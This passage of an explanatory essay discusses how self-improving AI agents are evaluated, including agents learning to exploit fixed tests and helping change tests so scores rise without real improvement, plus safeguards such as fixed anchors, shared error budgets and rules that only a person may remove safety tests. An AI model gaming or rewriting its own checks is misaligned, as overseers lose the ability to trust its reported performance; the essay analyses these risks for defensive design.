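An agent gradually learns to exploit a fixed test, which also may not cover new kinds of work. But if the agent helps change the test, it may become easier to pass. Pu and colleagues warn that scores can then rise because the measure changed, without any improvement in performance.

The Red Queen Gödel Machine solves part of this problem by letting the evaluator change while the anchor stays fixed. The anchor then needs protection instead of the evaluator, and it is easier to protect because it is only a set of examples with answers. However, the anchor in these experiments measured skill at reviewing and grading, so the results are not evidence that an evaluator would remain strict about safety.

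Wu, Yin and colleagues would treat a change to the test as a separate decision. An approval under the old test doesn't justify changing the test, and the error budget has to cover both tests. If the designers used ten tests in succession and gave each a new 5% budget, the total probability of a false acceptance could reach 50%. To keep the total at 5%, they could give each test only 0.5%.

A stricter rule is possible for safety requirements. The system may add safety tests by itself, but only a person may remove one. Progent has a similar rule for permissions, which may shrink automatically but not grow. Because a candidate must pass the old tests as well as the new ones, adding a test can't make a candidate that is unsafe by the old standard more likely to get through. This holds even if the agent proposes the new tests, though it could propose tests that are useless or block good changes.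 Outdated tests also accumulate. If a service starts to require receipts, an old test that forbids writing extra files could reject every correct program until a person removes that test.

None of these solutions provides the first reliable answers for a new kind of work. Iacob and colleagues could use existing human decisions on papers and human grades for proofs. A company whose agent starts negotiating with suppliers would have to collect such judgments first, and its staff might overlook the same risks in the examples as in their own negotiations.
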